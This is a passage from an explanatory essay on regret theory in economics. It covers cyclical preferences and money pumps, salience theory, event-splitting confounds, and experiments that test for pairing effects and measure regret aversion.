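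If every bet has a single value, the bet she chooses should also have the higher price. Regret theory does not require this, because pricing a bet means comparing it with a sure sum of money, and that comparison involves different regrets from a comparison with another bet. Take three equally likely states, let choiceless utility be dollars, and let Q(z) = z|z| again:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
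|---|---|---|---|
| Likely prize | $14 | $14 | $0 |
| Long shot | $24 | $0 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $9 | $9 | $9 |

The likely prize is $10 worse than the long shot in state 1 and $14 better in state 2. She chooses the likely prize because, with the differences squared, 196 is more than 100. The likely prize is $5 better than the sure $9 in two states and $9 worse in the third, so she chooses the sure $9, by 81 to 50. The long shot is $15 better than the sure $9 in one state and $9 worse in two, so she chooses the long shot, by 225 to 162.

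She prefers the likely prize to the long shot, the long shot to a sure $9, and a sure $9 to the likely prize. To her, the likely prize is exactly as good as a sure sum of about $8.20, and the long shot is exactly as good as about $9.94, so when she chooses between the two bets, she takes the one she prices lower.

Many psychologists attribute preference reversals to differences in how people process choosing and pricing. When people name a price, for example, they may give the dollar prizes too much weight and overprice the long shot. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested this in *Preference Reversal* (1989) by removing the pricing task, so that participants only made choices. The pattern still appeared, as a cycle among choices, which regret theory predicts. So overpricing cannot be the whole explanation, though it could still make reversals more common in experiments that ask for prices. The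 cycle does not show that regret was the cause, since other ways of comparing options can also produce one.

### Can someone exploit a person with cyclical preferences?

Suppose the regret-averse person holds gamble C from the cycle. She prefers B to C, so she pays a trader one cent to swap. She prefers A to B and pays another cent, then prefers C to A and pays a third. She now holds C again but has three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is the money-pump argument against cyclical preferences.

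Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that intransitive preferences like these can be rational. In their theory, A is not the same thing when she turns down B as when she turns down C, because she may have a different regret in each case. Transitivity would seem compulsory if A were the same in both. In the worked example, A was worth 2.33 when she gave up B and 1.67 when she gave up C, so she can want the first and not the second without contradiction.

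That argument defends the preferences, but it doesn't show that a trader couldn't exploit them by charging for each swap around the cycle. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden answered this "money pump" objection by extending the theory to choices among more than two actions. They argued that a person with cyclical preferences over pairs would neither keep trading forever nor lose all her money.

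John Quiggin later proposed that when people reject several options, they regret only the one that would have paid most. In the example with three gambles, the best available payoff is 3 in every state. A falls short of it by 2, 1 and 0 in the three states, B by 1, 0 and 2, and C by 0, 2 and 1. The states are equally likely, so the gambles tie, and someone who knows that all three are available has no reason to pay for a swap. The money pump works only if she treats each offer as a new choice between two options and forgets the ones she has already given up.

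She could still lose a few cents to a trader who reveals one offer at a time, and avoiding bankruptcy is a low standard for rationality. Philosophers who defend transitivity have also designed money pumps for people who look ahead. The reply also creates a problem for regret theory, because the theory's predictions for three or more options depend on which extension we adopt. Herweg and Müller see no consensus on this after more than thirty years. None of this affects regret theory as a description of behaviour, since people may choose in ways that a trader could exploit.

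A regret-averse person's preferences are transitive in one case. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that this happens when the options are independent lotteries and Q(z) is proportional to aᶻ − a⁻ᶻ for some number a greater than 1. Their formula then reduces to a separate score for each lottery, so she behaves as if each had a value of its own. With the same Q, her preferences can still cycle when the options share states, as in the three gambles above, where one gap of 2 again counts for more than two gaps of 1.

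### Is regret just another part of the outcome?

Counting regret as part of the outcome can remove the cycle as well as the Allais contradiction. When she chooses A over B, the possible results are "1 while missing 2", "2 while missing 3" and "3 while missing 1". When she compares A with C instead, they are "1 while missing 3", "2 while missing 1" and "3 while missing 2". If these are six different outcomes, A is a different option in each comparison, and she has not violated transitivity. Bell presented regret in roughly this way, as a second attribute of an outcome alongside money.

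This rescue could make expected utility theory impossible to test. If we can always redescribe outcomes after seeing what someone chose, we can make the theory fit any choice, including choosing B over A or switching repeatedly between them.

Regret theory avoids this problem by fixing in advance how the missed outcome counts. The same c and the same Q must apply to every pair of options, and Q must be convex for gains. These restrictions yield predictions that experiments can contradict. In the example, she must choose A over B, and if we rearrange B's payoffs to match A's in every state, she must be indifferent between them. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), participants' choices, taken together, depended on how outcomes were paired, but in the opposite direction to regret theory's prediction.

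Someone who prefers to call regret part of the outcome can adopt the same restrictions, which lead to the same predictions, so the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary.

### Salience theory: attention instead of emotion

People might also compare options state by state without feeling any regret. In *Salience theory of choice under risk* (2012), the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed that a large difference between two payoffs draws attention to the state in which it occurs, so people give that state more weight than its probability justifies.

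Lanzani illustrates this with someone who considers only the state with the largest difference between payoffs. In his version of the Allais problem, she can have 2,400 for certain or a gamble that usually pays 2,400, sometimes 2,500 and occasionally 0. The largest difference is between 2,400 and 0, so she takes the certain 2,400. The second problem replaces the shared payoff of 2,400 with 0. If the lotteries are independent, the largest difference is now between 2,500 and 0, and she chooses the riskier option. If they share states, it is still between 2,400 and 0, and she chooses the safer one. Regret theory makes the same predictions for both the independent and the shared-state versions.

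Herweg and Müller proved that this is no coincidence. In salience theory, a state's contribution to the choice between x and y is its probability multiplied by

w(x, y) × (v(x) − v(y))

where v is the value of a payoff and w is the extra weight that comes from attention. The weight does not depend on which option she is considering, so exchanging x and y only reverses the sign. It is also larger when one pair of payoffs spans a wider range than another. If x is greater than y and y is greater than z, the comparison of x with z therefore gets more weight than either of the smaller comparisons it contains, and it counts for more than the two of them together. That is the formal condition for regret aversion. If the weight were simply the size of the gap and v were equal to the payoff, the formula would be z|z| and the three gambles would form the same cycle.

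Salience theory is thus a special case of the general form of regret theory. It further assumes that adding the same amount to both payoffs in a state makes the difference between them less noticeable. For example, the difference between $1 and $2 stands out more than the difference between $101 and $102. Regret theory makes a similar prediction if choiceless utility flattens as payoffs rise, which Loomes and Sugden thought likely.

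Regret theory and salience theory agree closely about choices between pairs of gambles, so a pairing effect would be evidence for both, not for regret in particular. Herweg and Müller suggest other tests. Someone who fears regret should be willing to pay to avoid learning what the rejected option would have given her, while someone whose attention is merely drawn to large differences has no reason to pay. An experimenter could also change the payoffs and ask people how likely each state is. Under salience theory, their estimates should rise for states in which the payoffs differ most, whereas regret aversion should leave them unchanged.

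## Does it matter which outcomes fall in the same state?

Regret theory predicts pairing effects and outcome-only theories rule them out, so economists have been looking for these effects since the 1980s. They usually offer people the same two gambles twice and change only which payoffs fall in the same state.

*Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) reproduces a choice of this kind from an experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. A riskier gamble gives a 45% chance of winning 11, and a safer one gives a 55% chance of winning 7. Suppose that one draw from 100 numbered tickets decides both gambles, and that the riskier one wins on tickets 1 to 45. If the safer gamble wins on tickets 46 to 100, exactly one of the two always pays. If it wins on tickets 1 to 55 instead, it pays whenever the riskier gamble does, and also on tickets 46 to 55.

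This rearrangement can change a regret-averse person's choice. Let her choiceless utility be the square root of the prize, and let Q(z) = z|z| as before. When the winning tickets are separate, each gap is the full utility of a prize, so its square is the prize itself. The sum in favour of the riskier gamble is 0.45 × 11 − 0.55 × 7, or 1.10, so she takes it. When the tickets overlap, the gap on tickets 1 to 45 is the difference between √11 and √7, which is 0.45 when squared. On tickets 46 to 55 only the safer gamble pays, so the squared gap there is still 7. The sum becomes 0.45 × 0.45 − 0.10 × 7, or −0.50, and she switches to the safer gamble.

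Early results favoured regret theory. Loomes, alone and with Sugden, reported apparent pairing effects in 1987 and 1988. Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, then studied common ratio problems, some with real gains and others with real losses. Their design could separate the effect of changing the probabilities from that of changing the pairing. They found that changes in pairing shifted choices systematically in the direction regret theory predicts.

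### When the number of columns changes too

Experimenters usually present these choices as a table with one column for each state. With separate winning tickets, the example needs only two columns:

| Separate tickets, two columns | Tickets 1–45 | Tickets 46–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 11 | 0 |
| Safer gamble | 0 | 7 |

An experimenter could also draw an extra line through the second column:

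| Separate tickets, three columns | Tickets 1–45 | Tickets 46–55 | Tickets 56–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer gamble | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Every ticket pays what it paid before, but the prize of 7 now appears twice. If more people choose the safer gamble as a result, that is an event-splitting effect, which neither regret theory nor expected utility theory allows.

The version with overlapping tickets needs three columns anyway:

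| Overlapping tickets | Tickets 1–45 | Tickets 46–55 | Tickets 56–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier gamble | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer gamble | 7 | 7 | 0 |

This table pairs the outcomes differently from the two-column one and also splits an event. Both changes push people towards the safer gamble, so a shift in that direction is not good evidence for regret theory.

Splitting can have this effect even on someone who ignores the rejected option. Prospect theory normally assumes that people add up the probabilities of identical prizes before weighting them. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, describes a modified version in which they weight each column separately. Suppose that chances of 10%, 45% and 55% have weights of 0.19, 0.40 and 0.45, and that the value of a prize is again its square root. In the two-column table, the riskier gamble is worth 0.40 × √11, or 1.33, and the safer one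 0.45 × √7, or 1.19. When the prize of 7 is split into two columns, its weight rises to 0.19 + 0.40, or 0.59, and the safer gamble is worth 1.56. This person therefore switches to the safer gamble when the extra line appears and doesn't switch again when the tickets overlap, whereas the regret-averse person switches only when the tickets overlap.

In 1993 Starmer and Sugden tested for the two effects separately and concluded that splitting largely explained the earlier findings. According to Loewenfeld, the remaining pairing effect was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (Humphrey, 1995) confirmed the result in a new experiment, whether or not participants had complete information.

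Economists have suggested that splitting may work because people like seeing a prize more often, or because they dislike seeing more zeros. In the example, the extra line also gives the riskier gamble a second zero. Humphrey (2001), in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?*, still found splitting effects after controlling for the zeros, but they appeared less generally than before. He concluded that an aversion to zeros had probably contributed to the earlier effects.

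The effect of splitting can be large. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, gave 400 online participants 24 choices each and paid them for one. The experiment split the state in which the safer option paid more, and left every payoff and probability unchanged. The share choosing the safer option rose as follows:

| State split | No split | One split | Two splits | Three splits |
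|---|---|---|---|---|
| First column | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Last column | 50.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% |

Further splits strengthen the effect, but by less each time, and the third adds little. Guhling and Römeis explain this with a model in which each column's weight combines an equal share, which every column gets, with a part that depends on its probability and position. If one of two columns favours the safer option, that option has half of the equal shares. Splitting that column raises this to two thirds, then three quarters, then four fifths, so each split adds less.

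The position of the columns also affects choices. In one problem, splitting a column raised the safer option's share from 48.8% to 71.5% when both pieces stayed in place, but only to 64.0% when the larger piece moved to the far right. In another, a single split raised the share from 50.3% to 75.0%, about the same as the 75.5% reached with three splits and two pieces moved to the right. A test that isolates the effect of pairing therefore has to control the position of the columns as well as their number.

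### Salience theory and the second round of tests

In 2012, salience theory prompted researchers to look for pairing effects again. Because it is a special case of regret theory's general form, the new tests are relevant to both theories.

Many of the new experiments used the Allais problem. Both theories predict the usual answers only when the two gambles are independent. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer reported this pattern, as did Cary Frydman and Milica Mormann, who also tested an intermediate level of correlation. But in the second Allais problem, the shared-state version needs three columns and the independent version needs at least four. The fourth column repeats the riskier gamble's top prize and pairs it with a zero for the safer gamble. Splitting that prize across two columns could by itself make people more likely to choose the riskier gamble in the independent version, which would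 produce the Allais answers.

Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested this explanation on 296 students in Beijing. For 149 of them, the number of columns changed with the pairing, as in the earlier experiments. The other 147 always saw five columns. When the pairing changed, some of the safer gamble's payoffs moved to different columns, but each payoff still appeared in the same number of columns and with the same probabilities. The table gives the change in the share of Allais answers, minus the share of opposite answers, when the gambles became independent:

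| Allais problem | Number of columns changed | Five columns throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +46 points | +11 points |
| 2 | +24 points | −1 point |
| 3 | +28 points | −14 points |
| Average | +33 points | −1 point |

The large, consistent effect disappeared when the number of columns stayed the same. The remaining effects were statistically significant in the first and third problems but went in opposite directions, which neither theory predicts. The study by Bruhin and colleagues has the same confound because it also changed the display along with the pairing, so its evidence that the other option on offer influences choices is weaker than it seems.

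In a 2020 study, Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and Mats Köster gave 192 participants pairs of gambles to choose between. The two gambles in each pair had the same average and variance, but one usually paid well and occasionally badly, while the other usually paid modestly and occasionally very well. In one pair, the first gamble gave a 64% chance of 135 and a 36% chance of 60, and the second gave a 64% chance of 81 and a 36% chance of 156. When 156 falls in the same state as 60, the second gamble's upside stands out, and both salience theory and regret theory predict that more people will choose it. When 156 falls in the same state as 135, the upside looks small. In the three less lopsided pairs, the share choosing the second type of gamble was about 13 percentage points higher when its best prize coincided with the other gamble's worst. The other three pairs showed almost no effect, as the theory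 had predicted.

The pairing that hid the upside also needed an extra column, so splitting could explain the original result. Loewenfeld and Zheng could not reproduce that result even with the original numbers of columns. The share choosing the second type should have risen when the pairing was meant to make its upside stand out, but it fell from 56% to 42%. With three columns in both pairings, the share was 53% when the upside was hidden and 51% when it should have stood out. Splitting does not explain these figures well either. In the pairing meant to make the upside stand out, the extra column repeated the second type's lower payoff and the other gamble's higher one, so splitting should have made the second type less popular. Instead, 51% chose it with three columns, compared with 42% with two.

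Ostermair (2021), in *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory while controlling for display format*, independently registered a similar test. One part tested whether the 2020 result would hold after controlling for splitting. In the other, Ostermair used Frydman and Mormann's display but told participants that the gambles were uncorrelated, to see whether the choice pattern would still appear. According to Loewenfeld and Zheng, Ostermair reproduced the 2020 result, and so did Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster when they repeated their own experiment. But none of the three teams found the predicted pairing effect after controlling for splitting, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

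### A task that leaves nothing else to choose by

Even a well-controlled experiment of this kind can miss regret aversion. In the example with prizes of 11 and 7, suppose that choiceless utility equals the prize and Q(z) = z|z|. The riskier gamble's advantage then falls from 27.5 when the tickets are separate to 2.3 when they overlap. This regret-averse person still chooses it both times, so an experiment that records only choices would show no effect.

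*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, which Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng published in May 2026, avoids this problem by offering two gambles with identical payoffs and probabilities. The figures that follow come from the earlier version in Loewenfeld's thesis. In one task, a wheel of fortune selects one of three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
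|---|---|---|---|
| Big win | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Frequent win | 0 | 101 | 53 |

The big-win option beats the other by 101 in one state and falls short by 48 and 53 in the other two. The choice has the same structure as gamble A against gamble B in the earlier dice example, so outcome-only theories predict an even split. The two options differ only in how their payoffs are paired, so even slight regret aversion is enough to make someone prefer the big-win option. Each payoff appears once in each row, so splitting cannot favour either option. The experiment put the columns in a random order for each participant.

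People leaned the other way. In all three experiments, they chose the big-win option less than half the time:

| Experiment | Participants | Choices of the big-win option |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing laboratory, students | 289 | 48.1% |
| First online experiment | 145 | 45.1% |
| Second online experiment | 158 | 39.0% |

The laboratory result is close enough to 50% to be chance, but the online results are not. Loewenfeld attributes the differences to some combination of the participants, the display and the number of states. Some tasks had four or six states, and the lean was especially clear with six, where the frequent-win option is ahead in five. In a separate experiment in Toulouse, 144 students chose between two options, one plainly better than the other. With six states, 87% chose the better option when it also won more often, but only 59% did when it won less often. With three states,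 the gap was much smaller (90% against 84%).

People might favour one of two equally good options mainly to break the tie, so the second online experiment also included choices in which one option paid an extra 1, 3 or 9 in every state. The largest bonus was about 18% of the option's average payoff. People chose the worse option 27.1% of the time when the big-win option carried the bonus, compared with 15.2% when the frequent-win option did. So the way outcomes were paired led some people to give up money, though most still took the better option.

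### Comparing states or comparing columns?

In an ordinary table, the payoffs in a column belong to the same state and also sit next to each other on the screen, so people might compare them only because they are adjacent. Two further groups in the second online experiment, each with at least 150 participants, saw displays that separated the effect of sharing a state from the effect of being adjacent.

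One display kept the same payoffs next to each other but assigned them to different states, so that both options paid the same amount on every turn of the wheel. Neither choice could lead to regret, yet people chose the big-win option only 46.1% of the time. The other display kept the real pairing of the states but put equal payoffs next to each other. Participants had to match up the states across columns to see which option won more often, and they chose the big-win option 43.3% of the time.

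Both figures are significantly below 50%, so part of the effect comes from the layout and part from deliberate comparison of the states. The layout effect provides little evidence about regret, but the comparison effect is harder to reconcile with outcome-only theories, because someone who ignored the states would have seen two identical rows.

### A minority with a consistent pattern

An average of 39% could mean that everyone has a slight lean or that a few people have a strong one. Loewenfeld used a statistical method that groups participants by their patterns of choice, and four groups fitted the second online experiment best. The last three columns show how often each group chose the big-win option:

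| Group | Share of participants | Neither option has a bonus | Big-win option has the bonus | Frequent-win option has the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pairing | 49% | 48% | 99% | 2% |
| Strongly favours frequent wins | 17% | 23% | 33% | 23% |
| Weakly favours frequent wins | 21% | 41% | 77% | 8% |
| Chooses almost at random | 13% | 51% | 54% | 45% |

The largest group behaved as an outcome-only theory predicts. The 17% who strongly favoured frequent wins chose that option about two-thirds of the time even when the other option paid more. No group behaved as regret theory predicts. When the analysis allowed seven groups, one moderately preferred the big-win option, but it contained only 1.4% of participants.

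These shares are averages over the three displays, and pairing mattered more in the ordinary table than they suggest. Only 34% of participants ignored pairing there, while 19% strongly favoured frequent wins and 32% did so weakly. The weak preference was about half as common in the other two displays, which suggests that many of the people who showed it were responding to the layout. The strong preference looks more deliberate, because it was about as common when people had to match up the states themselves (22%) but much rarer when only the layout differed (9%).

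If the strong preference is real, neither an outcome-only theory nor regret theory explains it. These participants took account of what the other option would have paid, which an outcome-only theory does not allow for. But they gave several small shortfalls more weight than one large one, which is the opposite of regret aversion. We can't fix regret theory by reversing this assumption in its formula, because the theory needs regret aversion to explain the Allais answers.

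People may also prefer the option that is more likely to come out ahead, whatever the margin. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a laboratory experiment to compare this explanation with one in which the size of the gap matters, but each extra point matters less than the one before. The two explanations predict different choices when the margins are very unequal. If an option wins by 1 in two states and loses by 50 in the third, someone who only counts wins will take it. Someone who weights each gap by its square root will not, because the two wins add up to 2 and the loss counts for about 7.

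### What defenders of regret theory can reply

In 1993 Starmer and Sugden saw "a clear tendency" towards a pairing effect in their data and suggested that it might be more apparent in other problems. That was reasonable at the time, but the result from the task with identical payoffs is much harder to dismiss. That task should reveal even slight regret aversion, and people's choices leaned in the opposite direction.

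Another reply is that averages can hide individual differences. If some people are regret averse and others lean towards frequent wins, their choices can cancel out. Bruhin and colleagues had already sorted participants into types that followed expected utility theory, prospect theory or salience theory, even though prospect theory fitted the group best. The objection is reasonable for experiments that report only a group average, including most of the retests with a constant number of columns. It is much weaker for the second online experiment, which tested for a regret-averse group and found almost nobody in it.

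Defenders of salience theory could object that three columns make it too obvious that the two options contain the same payoffs. Partly to answer this objection, the second online experiment included tasks with six states, and people leaned further towards frequent wins. Loewenfeld also split every state in two to make the choice more complex. People chose less consistently, but the way payoffs were paired had no more influence than before.

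Defenders can argue more convincingly that people may anticipate regret only when they expect to learn what they missed. In the laboratory and the first online experiment, participants learned the result of some choices immediately, but this made no measurable difference. In the laboratory, they chose the big-win option 47.8% of the time with immediate feedback and 48.4% without it. Online, the figures were 44.8% and 45.4%. But at the end, everyone learned the result of the choice that determined their payment, so the experiments varied only the timing of feedback and could not show how people choose when they will never learn the result.

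The stakes were also small. Laboratory participants earned about 41 yuan on average and online participants 16 or 17, so missing the big win may not have caused enough regret to affect their choices. Most participants were Chinese, although the Toulouse students showed the same tendency.

Other kinds of evidence favour regret theory. Humphrey found cyclical choices that splitting could not explain. Bleichrodt and colleagues estimated the function Q for individuals and reported that most were regret averse. If those results hold up, defenders of regret theory need to explain why the same tendency does not appear in a task that should reveal it.

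An experiment to settle the matter would use identical payoffs and much larger real prizes. Some participants would know they were going to see what the rejected option would have paid, and others would know they were not. Each person would make enough choices to show a stable pattern, then face new payoffs and a display in which they had to match up the states across columns. If a sizeable group kept choosing the big-win option, gave up money for it, and did so more often when they expected to see the forgone outcome, that would be the evidence for regret theory that has been missing so far. If almost nobody did, even with large prizes and certain feedback, regret aversion could not be why many people give the Allais answers. Support for outcome-only theories would also require the preference for frequent wins to disappear in the new display.

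## Are preferences cyclical, and can regret aversion be measured?

Regret aversion hardly appears in choices between gambles with identical payoffs, but experiments on cyclical choices and measurements of the function Q give it more support.

### More cycles in one direction than in the other

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, asked 200 people to choose between gambles on 100 numbered tickets. Each person saw five sets of three options and chose between the options in each set two at a time. This set produced the most cycles:

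| Option | 40 tickets | 30 tickets | 30 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| Likely prize | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| Sure sum | £5 | £5 | £5 |

With Q(z) = z|z|, these options form the same cycle as in the preference reversal example. The likely prize is preferred to the long shot, the sure sum to the likely prize, and the long shot to the sure sum. Regret theory allows this cycle and rules out the reverse one. It also allows every consistent ranking, so preferences need not be cyclical under the theory.

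Of the 100 people who saw this set, 28 made the predicted cycle and one made the reverse. In each of the experiment's ten sets, between 14% and 29% of people cycled. The predicted direction was more common in every set, and significantly so in seven. Across the sets they saw, 98 people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the reverse direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

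Some cycles will occur by accident, because people make mistakes or pick at random when they are indifferent. Loomes and colleagues argued that accidental cycles should be equally common in both directions, so the excess of predicted cycles over opposite ones is stronger evidence than the total number. They also made carelessness less likely by putting the three choices in most sets on the same sheet and letting people go back and change their answers.

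Each person was paid according to their answer to one randomly selected question. Critics of earlier experiments had suggested that people might treat such an experiment as one big lottery and look for the best combination of answers, which could make individual answers misleading. This cannot explain why one cycle was more common than the other, because both cycles select each of the three options once and so contribute the same chances to the overall lottery.

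The excess also conflicts with the preference for frequent wins that Loewenfeld found. Someone who always picked the option more likely to pay more would choose the long shot over the likely prize (it pays more on 70 tickets), the likely prize over the sure sum (also on 70 tickets) and the sure sum over the long shot (on 60 tickets). These choices form the reverse cycle, which only one person made.

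### Did the display create the cycles?

Event splitting could help produce the predicted cycle. The £7.50 prize appeared in two columns when people compared the likely prize with the long shot, but in only one when they compared it with the sure sum. That could make the likely prize look better in the first comparison.

Starmer and Sugden tested this explanation in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998). They repeated the original experiments and added versions that controlled for splitting. The asymmetry reappeared, so they concluded that splitting was not the cause. Humphrey gives their figures for a set with prizes of £18, £8 and £4. In the original display, 12.2% of people made the predicted cycle and 2.2% made the reverse. With splitting controlled, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%. Cycles were less common when the options appeared in separate strips instead of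 shared columns, which fits regret theory if shared columns encourage people to compare payoffs state by state.

Humphrey at first disputed this conclusion. Different groups had seen the two displays, and the group that saw the controlled version seemed more cautious, even on a question that was identical in both. This difference could have hidden an effect of splitting.

Humphrey then ran an experiment in which all 80 participants saw every version, and the results mostly supported Starmer and Sugden. When he controlled for splitting, between 7.5% and 16.3% of people made the predicted cycle in each set, and at most 2.5% made the reverse cycle. Only two of 21 direct comparisons showed a significant splitting effect, and raising the prizes by 75% made little difference. He concluded that splitting was not necessary for the asymmetry, but he was less sure that regret was the cause. In many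 of the choices, people would never have learned what the rejected gamble would have paid.

### How errors can favour one direction

Errors can produce an asymmetry if people make more of them on some choices than on others. In one of the 1991 sets, 50 of the 100 participants ranked the options from the most likely prize to the least likely. Another 23 made the predicted cycle, and nobody made the reverse. Someone who truly has the common ranking needs only one mistake to show the predicted cycle, but two to show the reverse.

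*An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) showed that these data are compatible with nobody having cyclical preferences if the error rates on the three choices are 1%, 9% and 31%. For example, if 80 of the 100 people truly have the common ranking, these rates imply that about 50 of them will show it, 22 will show the predicted cycle and almost none will show the reverse. But if the error rate is the same for every choice, the best explanation is that 23% of people truly have cyclical preferences. We cannot determine from the original data which assumption is right.

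By asking every question twice, an experimenter can estimate error rates without assuming that preferences are transitive. If a person's preference stays the same and she errs with probability e each time, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). With an error rate of 31%, about 43% of people would change their answer.

Birnbaum and Schmidt did this with the set in the table above, using dollars and showing three columns in every choice. Among 314 students in California, 8% made the predicted cycle on one presentation and 7% on the other, but only 0.6% made it both times. Among 103 students in Hannover, 6% made it on each presentation and 3% both times. Someone with truly cyclical preferences and a 10% error rate on each choice would make the cycle both times about 53% of the time, so very few of these students can have had such preferences. The incentives were weak, since only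 ten of the Californians received a prize based on their choices and the Hannover students received a flat fee.

Humphrey had also repeated two of his sets, and the asymmetry persisted. But his figures are for the whole group, so they do not show whether the same people cycled twice.

### Measuring regret aversion

Instead of looking for cycles, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured utility and Q for 55 students in Barcelona. They used the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe had introduced in 1996 for measuring utility. Its first stage finds sums of money that are equally spaced in utility. A participant compares two gambles:

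- a one-third chance of €20, and otherwise €16
- a one-third chance of x₁, and otherwise €11

A computer varies x₁ over a series of choices until she is roughly indifferent. According to regret theory, the advantages of the two gambles then balance:

⅓ Q(c(x₁) − c(20)) = ⅔ Q(c(16) − c(11))

Next, x₁ replaces €20 in the first gamble, and the computer looks for the sum x₂ that makes her indifferent again:

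⅓ Q(c(x₂) − c(x₁)) = ⅔ Q(c(16) − c(11))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Since Q always rises with the gap, the step from x₁ to x₂ adds as much utility as the step from €20 to x₁. Three more rounds give five steps of equal utility. On average, the steps ended at about €35, €48, €62, €77 and €93, so utility was nearly proportional to money.

Utility can be measured for someone with cyclical preferences, even though her gambles have no fixed values. Each equation describes a single choice between two gambles, and regret theory has a formula for such choices. The method doesn't need transitivity because it never uses two choices to infer a third.

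The second stage measures Q, counting one utility step as Q = 1. The participant compares a chance p of x₄, and otherwise €20, with the same chance of x₃, and otherwise z. The first gamble is one step ahead with probability p, and the second is ahead by the gap between €20 and z the rest of the time. When she is indifferent,

Q(c(z) − c(20)) = p / (1 − p)

With a 75% chance, the gap must count for as much as three single steps, so it would have to be three steps wide if Q were linear. On average, a gap of only about 1.7 steps was enough, so large gaps counted disproportionately. The curve that best fitted the averages raised the gap to the power 1.89, close to the squaring in z|z|. A second measurement with different sums gave a power of 1.73.

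Most individuals were also regret averse. Based on the area under the curve, Q was convex for 37 people and concave for 4 in the first measurement, and convex for 41 and concave for 5 in the second. The convex share is about 90% each time, but this excludes people whose answers were inconsistent or did not fit regret theory. As a share of the 54 people who understood the task, it is 69% in the first measurement and 76% in the second. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the convexity was statistically significant for only 10 people in the first measurement and 19 in the second.

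### Regret or probability weighting?

Prospect theory can explain the same answers without regret. It predicts that the gap between €20 and z will be w/(1 − w) steps, where w is the weight a person gives to the probability p. If she treats a 75% chance as if it were 63%, the gap is 1.7 steps, as in the experiment. The average answer for a 25% chance corresponds to a weight of about 35%. These weights fit the usual pattern in prospect theory, in which people give small chances too much weight and large chances too little.

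Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a 50% chance. Regret theory predicts a gap of exactly one step, whatever the shape of Q, while prospect theory predicts it only if a 50% chance has a weight of one half. The average gap was close to one step, but this agreement is less impressive because they had excluded seven people whose gaps were too far from one step, and four more in the first measurement for the same reason. With everyone included, the difference in the first measurement was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

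A larger study found weaker evidence of regret aversion. *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* (Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng, 2023) used the same method with about 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some chose between sums of money and others between hypothetical medical treatments. The analysis of Q included 312 people after exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks or giving implausible answers. Based on the area under the curve, 181 of them were classified as regret averse and 131 as the opposite. Based on a comparison of slopes along the curve, 51 were classified as regret averse and 84 as the opposite, with the rest unclear. The results for money and health were similar.

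Online participants may answer less carefully than students in a laboratory, and random answers would make the two groups more equal in size. Even so, if 90% of people share a trait, most participants should show it however researchers summarise the curve.

### A test designed for each person

Most experiments on cycles give everyone the same gambles, which may suit only a few people's preferences. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, avoided this problem by first measuring utility and Q for 54 students in Rotterdam. They then built 14 sets of gambles from each student's own utility steps. One set looked like this, with each number standing for the sum of money that many steps above €20:

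| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The three states are equally likely. When A is compared with B, B with C, or C with A, the first option is two steps better in one state and one step worse in the other two. Anyone with a convex Q should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if Q is only slightly convex.

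Thirty-five students measured as regret averse and 15 as the opposite, so predicted cycles should have been common. But only between 0% and 9.3% of students made the predicted cycle, depending on the set, and between 1.9% and 13% made the reverse. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce each cycle 12.5% of the time. Fifteen students cycled only in the predicted direction and 12 only in the reverse. After allowing for errors, Baillon and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences were transitive.

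Q was clearly curved for ten students. None of them cycled in more than three of the 14 sets, but within this small group, students with a more convex Q made more of the predicted cycles.

### Why people with a convex Q may not cycle

Moderate regret aversion produces a cycle only when the options are closely matched. In the 1991 set, with prizes of £10, £7.50 and £5, a person who raises each gap to the power 1.7 instead of squaring it ranks the likely prize first, the long shot second and the sure sum last. Her preferences would form a cycle only if the power were above about 1.8. This might explain why Birnbaum and Schmidt found so few cycles, but it cannot explain the Rotterdam results, because those gambles should produce a cycle at any power above 1.

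Measurement error offers a partial explanation. In the Barcelona study, the correlation between people's estimated powers in the first and second measurements was only 0.02. Most people were convex both times, but how convex they were in one measurement barely predicted how convex they were in the other. The Rotterdam students changed their answers to about a quarter of repeated questions, so some of their utility steps were probably unequal. One of two gambles meant to be closely matched could then have been clearly better. Baillon and colleagues found little sign of this when they checked, for example, whether differences in expected value explained the choices.

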